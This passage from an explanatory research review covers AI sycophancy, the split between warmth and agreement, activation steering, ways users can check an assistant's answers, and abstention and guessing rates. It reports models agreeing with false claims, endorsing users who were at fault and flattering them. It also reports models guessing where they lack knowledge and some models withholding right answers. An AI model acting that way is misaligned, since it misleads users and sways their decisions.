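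The no-tone control measures d directly. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, d was about 6, and subtracting it from the warm result leaves a w of about zero. This comparison also has a weakness, because the warm replies had been rewritten and the original replies had not. If rewriting also made the replies clearer, that could hide a harmful effect of warmth. In the earlier study, both the warm and the cold replies were rewrites, so any gain in clarity applied to both.

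The earlier study may also have had a smaller d. In Shi and colleagues' study, training on the original replies cut mathematics scores by 14 points for Llama and 27 for DeepSeek, though not for Qwen. The earlier study's warm models did about as well at mathematics as the original models. The newer study used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage.

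The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, while Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions. Warmth may do less harm when a model only has to pick an option. This would fit the earlier study, where most of the warm models kept their scores on the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The sycophancy tests are even less comparable. In the newer study, a user described her views on philosophy, language research or politics, and the model chose between set answers to a question on that subject. Many of these questions have no agreed right answer, so the test does not show whether a model endorses false factual claims. The models also chose the user's opinion about 95% of the time before any training. That left little room for an increase, so the lack of one is weak evidence that warmth doesn't make models agree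 more.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth itself can reduce accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the warm instructions without extra training, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, a drop that distribution shift from training can't explain. An instruction to save warmth for emotional messages and be direct about facts kept the score at 90.4%. Llama's mathematics score instead rose from 39.0% to 64.6% under the warm instructions, possibly because the longer instructions led it to work through problems more carefully.

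The researchers also built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the subject, with firm replies to false beliefs and warm ones to people in distress. One test measured whether a model under pressure stayed honest about what it appeared to believe. After uniformly warm training, all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on this test. After training with the varied tone, two models scored 6 and 8 points lower and the third scored 20 points higher. This part of the study lacked a no-tone control, so it only compares the two styles and doesn't show how much warmth alone lowered scores.

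Emotional messages can also reduce accuracy without making a model more agreeable. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to their test questions. These additions made the models slightly less likely to choose the user's opinion, but accuracy on a test of medical reasoning fell for five of the six model versions. The original Llama model dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Some of the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sad users could have a similar cause, although that study excluded most outright refusals from its analysis.

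Both warmth and the training itself probably contribute to the errors, by amounts that vary between models. A better experiment would train the same models separately on original, neutrally rewritten, warm and cold replies, then have them all answer in their own words questions that contain false beliefs.

### Two scores for one conversation

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, designed a test that scores sycophancy separately from what they call calibrated validation. A test that counts any sympathy as sycophancy can't show whether a model treats a user's feelings separately from her claims. A conversation fails on sycophancy if, for example, the assistant gives in to pressure without new evidence, offers undeserved praise or buries an unwelcome conclusion. It fails on calibrated validation if the assistant ignores or misrepresents what the user said about her feelings or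 circumstances, or overrides her decisions.

In one example, a frustrated team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help writing a complaint. A good reply would recognise the frustration but point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the leader later produced a message in which the colleague admitted it, the assistant should change its view, and refusing to do so would also count as a failure.

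The test has 500 scenarios, 390 aimed at sycophancy and 110 at validation. A language model plays the user and sends five messages, adapting each one to the assistant's last reply. Another model grades the whole conversation from 1 to 4, and a grade of 2 or worse counts as a failure. Its grades agreed with those of human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

The researchers first tested eight recent models with a baseline system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Validation failures were much rarer, at 5.5% or less, for every model except Grok, which had a rate of 26.4%.

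Grok was therefore the least sycophantic model but also the coldest. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same sycophancy rate, 27.4%, with validation failures in only 0.9% of scenarios. So a model doesn't have to be cold to be among the least sycophantic, though sycophancy in more than a quarter of scenarios is still a lot.

Pulipaka and colleagues then used a "factual" prompt to tell the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models, but validation failures rose in all eight, significantly in five. They also tried an "optimal" prompt on four models, which kept the rules about standing firm but included instructions to be proportionately warm and acknowledge what the user had shared. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

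| | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Factual prompt | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Optimal prompt | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The optimal prompt seems to give developers most of the benefit of the factual prompt without the coldness. All four models had at most about half as many sycophancy failures as at baseline, and none had more validation failures.

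This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote the prompt to score well under their own rules and adjusted it by hand until it did. Many of its instructions match rules that the grading model checks. The models may have learned from the prompt what scores well with this grader, such as a sentence acknowledging the user's frustration, and might do less well with real people or other graders.

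Pulipaka and colleagues present the prompt as a demonstration of what targeted instructions can do on their test, not as a recommended fix. It shows that these models can be both warm and accurate more often than they normally are. It would be fairer to settle the prompt's wording in advance and then test it on new scenarios, with different scoring rules and human judges.

The results with the factual prompt are more convincing because the researchers did not tune that prompt to make models colder. They also tried a three-sentence instruction to be accurate, which raised validation failures for three of four models. An instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still raised them for two.

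These rates don't measure how often an assistant is sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke failures, with users who kept pressing their case. They also made two candidates for each scenario and favoured the one on which an earlier run of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, which probably made that model's rates look worse. The finding most relevant to everyday use may be that 94% of the sycophantic passages the grader cited came after the assistant's first reply. The models in Saadat and Nemzer's study also gave up some right answers when challenged.

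### Warmth and agreement inside a model

Researchers can also look for warmth and agreement in a model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern associated with a behaviour such as praise, researchers average the activations for examples that contain praise, average those for examples that don't, and subtract the second from the first. The result is called a direction. They can then steer the model by adding some of that direction while it generates a reply:

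new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive strength should increase praise and a negative one should reduce it. If changing one behaviour also changes another, the model probably doesn't keep the two fully separate.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) applied this method to three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Their examples were mostly simple sums and facts that the model knew. If a user said that 18 − 12 = 5, the model could call her brilliant while correcting her, or agree without praising her.

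The three behaviours had different directions, and the researchers could change each one with little effect on the others. In one Qwen model, steering agreement with false claims changed its frequency by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the other two behaviours each changed by an average of about one point or less. Agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims looked nearly the same early in the model's processing but separated later.

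A developer could therefore remove flattery from a model and leave it just as willing to endorse false claims, or reduce those endorsements and leave the flattery. So it matters which kind of sycophancy OpenAI measured in August 2025. The result also suggests a developer can reduce false agreement without making a model contradict users who are right. But a reply can be warm without praising anyone, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test warmth.

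Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, mainly on Llama 2, a model from 2023. They found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy were correlated, meaning they pointed partly the same way. The table gives the model's scores before and after steering; a higher score means more of the trait.

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
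|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by the usual method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the directions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the warmth, a trade-off similar to the one with the factual prompt in FIGS. Adding warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because sycophancy was already high and the steering raised warmth by only 4.5 points.

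The last row shows a partial remedy. Because the two directions overlap, steering along one also shifts the activations along the other. Ogasawara and colleagues transformed the activations so that the two directions were at right angles, which let them adjust each one separately. This recovered some of the lost warmth, but the score of 43.0 was still well below the original 61.5.

The overlap may come partly from the examples rather than the model. The researchers tried to keep the content of their warm and cold replies the same, but the cold ones still tended to be shorter. Some examples were probably also both warm and sycophantic. Even after the researchers separated the directions, hardly any examples fell in the region for warm but not sycophantic replies.

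More examples of honest but kind disagreement might help developers train a model to be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using conversations such as those between a skilled therapist and clients, but they leave open whether this would work.

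## Can users tell warmth from agreement?

A user can see warmth in a single reply from its compliments and sympathy, but sycophantic agreement is harder to see. If she says her parking ticket is void and the assistant agrees, she can't tell from the reply whether it would have said the same to someone who thought the ticket was valid. To find out, she would need to see the reply that person received.

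### When agreement seems sincere

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's manner and its stance separately. They had 224 US adults discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Every chatbot began with an overview of benefits and risks and asked for the participant's opinion. The adaptive chatbots then argued only for the participant's side, while the consistent ones kept presenting both sides. Some chatbots of each kind were complimentary, using phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest were neutral and professional.

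Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how authentic the chatbot seemed. In one item, they rated whether it was pretending to please its users.

| Perceived authenticity | Argued the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary manner | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it shifted to the user's side, while a neutral one seemed more authentic. People who found a chatbot authentic also tended to trust it. Sun and Wang conclude that this shift lowers trust in complimentary chatbots and raises it in neutral ones.

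The evidence for this is fairly thin. The effect of agreement differed between the two manners (p = .033), but the published standard errors suggest that neither row's gap would be significant by itself. Authenticity is only one influence on trust. Chatbots that took the user's side irritated people less, and complimentary ones gave a stronger sense of human contact. Less irritation and a stronger sense of contact both went with higher trust. Sun and Wang don't compare average trust across the four chatbots, so the one that both flattered and agreed may not have been the least trusted.

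Participants' comments suggest why agreement without flattery can fail to raise suspicion. Of those whose chatbot flattered them and took their side, 26 were sceptical, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot took his side in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement, but credited his own arguments, saying "I think I was making good points". People usually believe their opinions are right, so they expect a fair judge to share them. Flattery gives them another explanation for the agreement, that the chatbot is trying to please them.

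People can miss a chatbot's agreement even when it hurts their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students used two chatbots to repair faulty machine-learning programs. One chatbot tended to confirm the students' mistaken ideas and the other tended to correct them, but the researchers did not make either one more flattering. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, and 17 of the 24 described no difference related to agreement. Some blamed how they had asked their questions.

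### Advice about one's own conduct

Agreement may do more harm in a quarrel, where there is often no record of who was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

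The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts, then read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the replies endorsed their conduct.

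| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also liked the endorsing replies better. In the first and third experiments, they rated the AI's competence 6% to 8% more trustworthy, its integrity 6% to 9% more trustworthy, and their own likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

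No group received a neutral reply, so the experiments don't show how much of each gap came from endorsement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out such a group because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became surer that they were in the right may have been correct. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them.

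In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to people's belief that they were right or to their willingness to make amends. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, however, warm wording did increase agreement with wrong answers. Endorsement raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm, which fits Sun and Wang's result, but this effect was barely significant. Making an assistant's tone cooler would therefore probably not stop its agreement from influencing people.

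Participants often called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes a similar pattern among 3,285 people who discussed politics with chatbots. They saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

### Judging other people's conversations

People are much better at spotting sycophancy when they know what to look for. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire through three studies with 877 people. Participants read a conversation between a person and a chatbot, then rated statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. In the second and third studies, the researchers instructed the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the person or to challenge their view.

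The statements form three groups, which the researchers call facets. The table gives average ratings from the second study and correlations from the second and third studies. A negative correlation means that one rating tended to fall as the other rose.

| | Example | High-sycophancy chatbot | Low-sycophancy chatbot | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
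| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 4.46 | 2.70 | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 3.82 | 2.17 | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Whole scale | | 4.09 | 2.70 | 0.32, 0.24 | −0.08, −0.11 |

On the whole scale, the gap between the two chatbots was very large in both studies (Cohen's d = 2.32 and 1.57). These gaps correspond to AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.87, far higher than people achieved in telling right answers from wrong ones.

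But the instructions changed agreement and flattery together, so a rater who noticed only the flattery would still have rated the right chatbot as more sycophantic. The studies show that people can recognise the combination, but they don't show whether people can tell warmth from agreement. The FIGS test scores the two separately, but it uses a language model rather than people to grade the answers.

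The correlations suggest that people may confuse warmth with agreement. Raters who saw more uncritical agreement also saw more empathy. Those who saw more flattery did not, and they trusted the chatbot less. People may feel understood when a chatbot agrees with them, but the correlations can't rule out that the agreeable chatbots were also kinder in other ways.

Rehani and colleagues caution that their participants were judging other people's conversations. A rater has no side in the dispute, and the questionnaire prompts her to look for flattery and unquestioned assumptions. Someone in a dispute already believes her own account, so an assistant that repeats it sounds accurate. The assistant also has only her account to work from. The students who used the agreeing chatbot in *Invisible Saboteurs* were in this position, and most of them didn't notice that it was agreeing with them. A direct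 test would have people rate their own conversations and then have strangers rate the same ones.

User ratings can also fail to reflect large differences between assistants. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with the resulting chatbots. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers. The model ended with the right answer 60% of the time by default, 9% when told to agree even if that made it less accurate, and 82% when told to put accuracy first.

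Participants rated the default chatbot and the most agreeable one about equally for respect, satisfaction and trust. They rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than either, and trusted it less than the default one. But they were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to see the accuracy-first chatbot's accuracy. The instructions changed the chatbots' tone as well as how much they agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't say which change participants disliked.

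### Four tests in a dispute over a deposit

Users who can't rely on their impression of one reply can compare it with others, and some already do. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions in which users described posing as someone else, asking neutral questions and proposing deliberately bad ideas. The researchers did not measure how well these methods work.

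Suppose a tenant moves out after three years, and her landlord keeps $600 of her deposit, $450 to repaint a wall with eight screw holes and $150 to clean the oven. She tells an assistant this and says he is robbing her, because the holes are obviously normal wear and tear. Normal wear and tear is ageing from ordinary use, and tenants generally don't have to pay for it. The assistant replies: "I'm so sorry, moving is stressful enough without this. You're right to stand up for yourself. Screw holes are normal wear and tear, so he must return the full $600."

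She opens a new chat, since the old one contains her opinion, and gives the same facts without saying which side she is on. She names her state and asks which deductions its rules allow. If the assistant now says that eight screw holes may count as damage, depending on the lease, and that a landlord can often charge for a dirty oven, the change suggests that her opinion shaped the first reply.

This happens often enough to make the test worthwhile. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, Naveed and Fain found that the default model chose the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where a model that ignored her view would average about 50%. Suppose the model simply follows the user on a share f of the questions and matches her view half the time on the rest. Its rate of agreement is then

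f + 0.5 × (1 − f)

For this to come to between 72% and 80%, f must be between about 43% and 60%.

The test doesn't show that the neutral answer is right. The assistant may also guess her side, because tenants probably ask this question more often than landlords. If she describes "a few marks" in one chat and "eight screw holes" in the other, she can't tell whether her opinion or the description changed the answer.

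In another new chat, the tenant writes as the landlord, gives the same facts, and says that the deductions are obviously fair. If the assistant tells the landlord that he may keep the $600 but tells the tenant that he must return it, at least one answer is wrong, and the assistant's agreement gives her no evidence about who is right.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests a simple test, which is to ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer and then whether they are getting shorter. It is likely to say yes both times. Naveed and Fain tested 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides, and the default model cleared both parties of blame in 24.6% of pairs. Telling the model to put accuracy first reduced this only to 19.4%, so such an instruction does not replace asking from both sides.

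A changed verdict doesn't prove that the assistant was being agreeable. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports research in which changing the pronouns or tone of such stories could flip a model's advice. To check for this instability, the tenant can repeat her original message in a new chat. If the verdict changes, the assistant gives inconsistent answers to this question regardless of who asks. If it gives both parties the same verdict, it probably isn't just siding with whoever asks, but it could be applying another state's rule both times.

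She asks the assistant for the **strongest evidence the landlord could produce** to justify each deduction. The assistant might list a lease clause about holes in walls, a report from the day she moved in and dated photographs of the oven. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, so this question may bring up something the first reply left out. The answer also gives her a list of records to look for.

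The assistant's answer doesn't show how strong the landlord's case is, because an assistant asked for a case against the tenant will usually write one, even if the landlord has no photographs and the lease never mentions holes. The strength of the case depends on whether the evidence on the list exists.

Crossing out the sympathy and praise in an assistant's first reply can help a user see whether the rest agrees with her. The Decoder quotes an example from Cheng and colleagues' study. Someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". Without the compliment, the reply says only that the person did nothing wrong and that the park should have had bins.

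In the tenant's case, two claims remain: screw holes are normal wear and tear, and the landlord must return the full $600. The second doesn't follow from the first, because $150 of that was for the oven, which the reply never mentions. The reply also tells her she was right to stand up for herself, and this reassurance might have kept her from noticing the gap.

Crossing out the kind words doesn't show whether the remaining claims are true or restore facts that the assistant left out. In the experiments on political chatbots, validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but it was the one-sided choice of facts that made people more extreme and more certain. This test removes the validation but leaves the one-sided choice of facts, so it works best together with the question about evidence against her.

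The tenant still has to check the records. Her lease may require her to fill holes before leaving, and her state's rules may limit what a landlord can charge for repainting a wall that was three years old. If her photographs from moving day show a clean oven, she has a good argument for the $150, whatever the assistant told her about the wall.

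## Does "I don't know" make an assistant's other answers more credible?

Suppose the tenant asks the same assistant how much a landlord in her state can charge for repainting a three-year-old wall, and it replies that it doesn't know. Someone who admits not knowing one thing often seems more believable about the rest, since she evidently doesn't bluff. That reasoning applies to an assistant only if the assistant tends to say "I don't know" to questions it would have got wrong.

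An assistant that would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all might instead abstain on 20. If it abstains at random, it loses about 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about 56 of the other 80 are right, which is still 70%. If 16 of the 20 would have been wrong, 66 of the other 80 are right, or 82.5%, but the user sees 20 abstentions in both cases.

### Reliability and guessing

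Let c be the share of all questions that an assistant answers correctly, w the share it answers wrongly and b the share it leaves blank by abstaining, so that c + w + b = 1. Then

reliability when answering = c / (c + w)

rate of guessing when ignorant = w / (w + b)

A user judging an answer needs to know the assistant's reliability, which is the chance that a typical answer is right. The guessing rate, by contrast, is the share of questions the assistant answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it didn't get right. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports this figure as the "hallucination rate".

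The table compares two hypothetical assistants on the same 1,000 questions. The bold one answers 60% correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. The cautious one answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest.

| | Bold assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 55 |
| Abstentions | 164 | 445 |
| Reliability when answering | 72% | 90% |

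The bold assistant would score higher on a test that counts right answers, but 28% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 10% for the cautious assistant.

The cautious assistant also gives the user no answer to 445 questions. The bold assistant gives 100 more right answers than the cautious one, but also 181 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, and an abstention does neither, the bold assistant is the better choice only when L is below 100/181, or about 0.55. L could be that low for film trivia, but is very unlikely to be for a filing deadline.

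An assistant that answered only the easiest questions would almost always be right, but it would be of little use. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but declined 57% of the answerable questions.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

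The table shows results from October to December 2026. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. For example, if g is the guessing rate and n is the net score as a fraction, then c = (n + g) / (1 + g), which gives 65% for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Guessing rate | Net score | Reliability when answering |
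|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | about 65% to 79% | 59% | | about 76% to 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 96% |

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the figures for Opus and the two Gemini models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the guessing rate for Astra and ranks Astra second to Fable for right answers, which is the reason for the range.

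Fable knows the most and has the best net score, yet its answers are less reliable than those of either Gemini model. A net score can hide this because each right answer cancels a wrong one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports September results, on the earlier version of the test, for two models with nearly equal net scores, GPT-6 Astra (43) and Argon (42). Astra got 63% of the questions right and guessed wrong on 51% of the rest, while Argon got 50% right and guessed wrong on 15% of the rest. When they answered, Astra was right about 77% of the time and Argon about 87%.

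The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but its figures don't fit that definition, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false.

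A low guessing rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. If a model knew only 5% of the answers and guessed on 8% of the rest, just 40% of the answers it gave would be right.

The rate also depends on the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so users who look up their assistant's rate need the one for the setting they use.

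Models have improved quickly on this test. When the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In April 2026, the lowest guessing rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, and the highest share of right answers was 57%. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask, so an assistant should do better on everyday questions. But at Argon's error rate of about 4%, the Michigan voter would still gain by opening the state's page, since checking is worthwhile for her at any error rate above about 1.1%.

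### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn to spell words correctly from many examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if someone's birthday appears once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish the true date from the other 364.

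The proof uses a language model as a judge of statements, accepting those to which the model gives a high enough probability. If that judge often can't tell true statements from false ones, the model must also produce false ones, at roughly twice the judge's error rate or more. In a simplified setting, it follows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

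The result applies to a model before further training, which can teach it to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers test models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more, on average, than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

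A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right expects to score

p − L × (1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 point therefore makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The AA-Omniscience net score uses a penalty of 1, so it still rewards an answer that is 51% likely to be right. Someone asking about a drug dose would want a much higher threshold.

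In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce guessing. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models tested but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

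The proofs and the experiment show that ordinary tests reward guessing, but not how much of today's guessing those tests have caused, since developers also use other measures. Some rankings have begun to reward abstention. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the index gives 10% of its weight to the share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses. The bold assistant in the example would get 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 41 = 8.05 points from these two components, and the cautious one would get 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 89 = 9.45.

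### Do models abstain on the right questions?

Kalai and colleagues also told the four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, how confident they had to be to answer. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had never answered. By the formula above, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold. A user who tells an assistant to answer only if it is 90% sure may get fewer wrong answers, but she shouldn't assume that 90% of the answers she gets are right.

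GPT-4o, an older model, made the opposite mistake by abstaining too often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models four possible answers to each question and a stated threshold for abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A random guess among four answers has a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold.

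In Moon's experiments, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models abstained. He tested four small open models, each at three stages of training, on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When he added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

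A model can say "I don't know" often without saying it at the right times. When Moon required the models to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. So when they answered only about 9%, they must have withheld right answers to at least a quarter of all the questions, on average. They barely used the threshold even when he told them the probability that their answer was correct, which suggests that misjudging this probability was not their only problem. But these models were much smaller than the ones in popular assistants, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

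Models seem less likely to decline unclear questions than impossible ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six advanced models on 6,069 pictures paired with instructions for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction didn't make clear which object it meant. If assistants behave similarly with text, one that would say it doesn't know the parking rules of an imaginary town might still guess which of several Springfields a user lives in.

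*PhantomBench* (2026) cites research in which training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer when they don't know, which would fit Gemini 4 Carbon's higher guessing rate at high effort. *PhantomBench* also found that how models handle invented concepts is a good guide to how they handle rare real ones. A question about a made-up by-law may therefore be a better test of whether an assistant bluffs on obscure subjects than the trick questions people usually try.

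### How people respond to abstention

Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned 599 participants to five versions of an AI system, each of which gave 18 replies. One version always answered, two abstained twice, and two abstained four times. In each pair that abstained equally often, one version said only that it couldn't answer, and the other added a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. In every version, half of the answers were false.

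Average satisfaction with the version that always answered was 3.38 on a five-point scale. Participants were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, which implies ratings of roughly 3.8 and 3.0. Abstentions without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when the system abstained twice, but only to 1.4 when it abstained four times, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

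People therefore preferred a false answer to none, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They didn't need the answers and weren't harmed by wrong ones, so a tenant who lost $600 by relying on a false answer might well feel differently. But developers often collect ratings before users discover an error, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up signal. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could teach models to guess, which would add to the effect of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

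Participants' ratings of the system as a whole did not differ reliably between the five versions, except that people who dislike uncertainty gave the version that always answered a rating 0.41 points higher than the others. Letting an assistant occasionally say "I don't know" may therefore lose a developer less goodwill than the ratings of single replies would imply.

Participants also rated the abstaining systems' answers as no more accurate than those of the system that always answered. They were right in this experiment, because the researchers had rotated the abstentions across questions so that abstaining removed as many true answers as false ones. But participants couldn't have known this, and a real assistant's abstentions can be evidence about the accuracy of its other answers.

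Suppose a user is equally likely to have the bold or the cautious assistant from the earlier table. Together the two give 1,391 answers, of which 1,100 are right, so she should start out 79% confident in an answer. If her assistant then abstains on a question, the chance that she has the cautious one rises from 50% to 73%, because the cautious one abstains 44.5% of the time and the bold one 16.4%. Her confidence in its next answer should therefore rise to about 84%.

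This increase is modest, and it depends on the two assistants differing as they do in the table. The questions an assistant does answer are evidence that it is the bold one. If it answered nearly everything and abstained once, she probably has the bold assistant. She also has to allow for the difficulty of her questions, since even a bold assistant may abstain often on obscure ones.

A user can test her own assistant more directly. When it says "I don't know," she can ask for its best guess, look up the answer, and tally these guesses separately from the answers it gave without being pressed. If the guesses are right about as often as the other answers, the assistant's "I don't know" gives her no reason to trust those other answers more.

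## Which refusals can a user reasonably trust?

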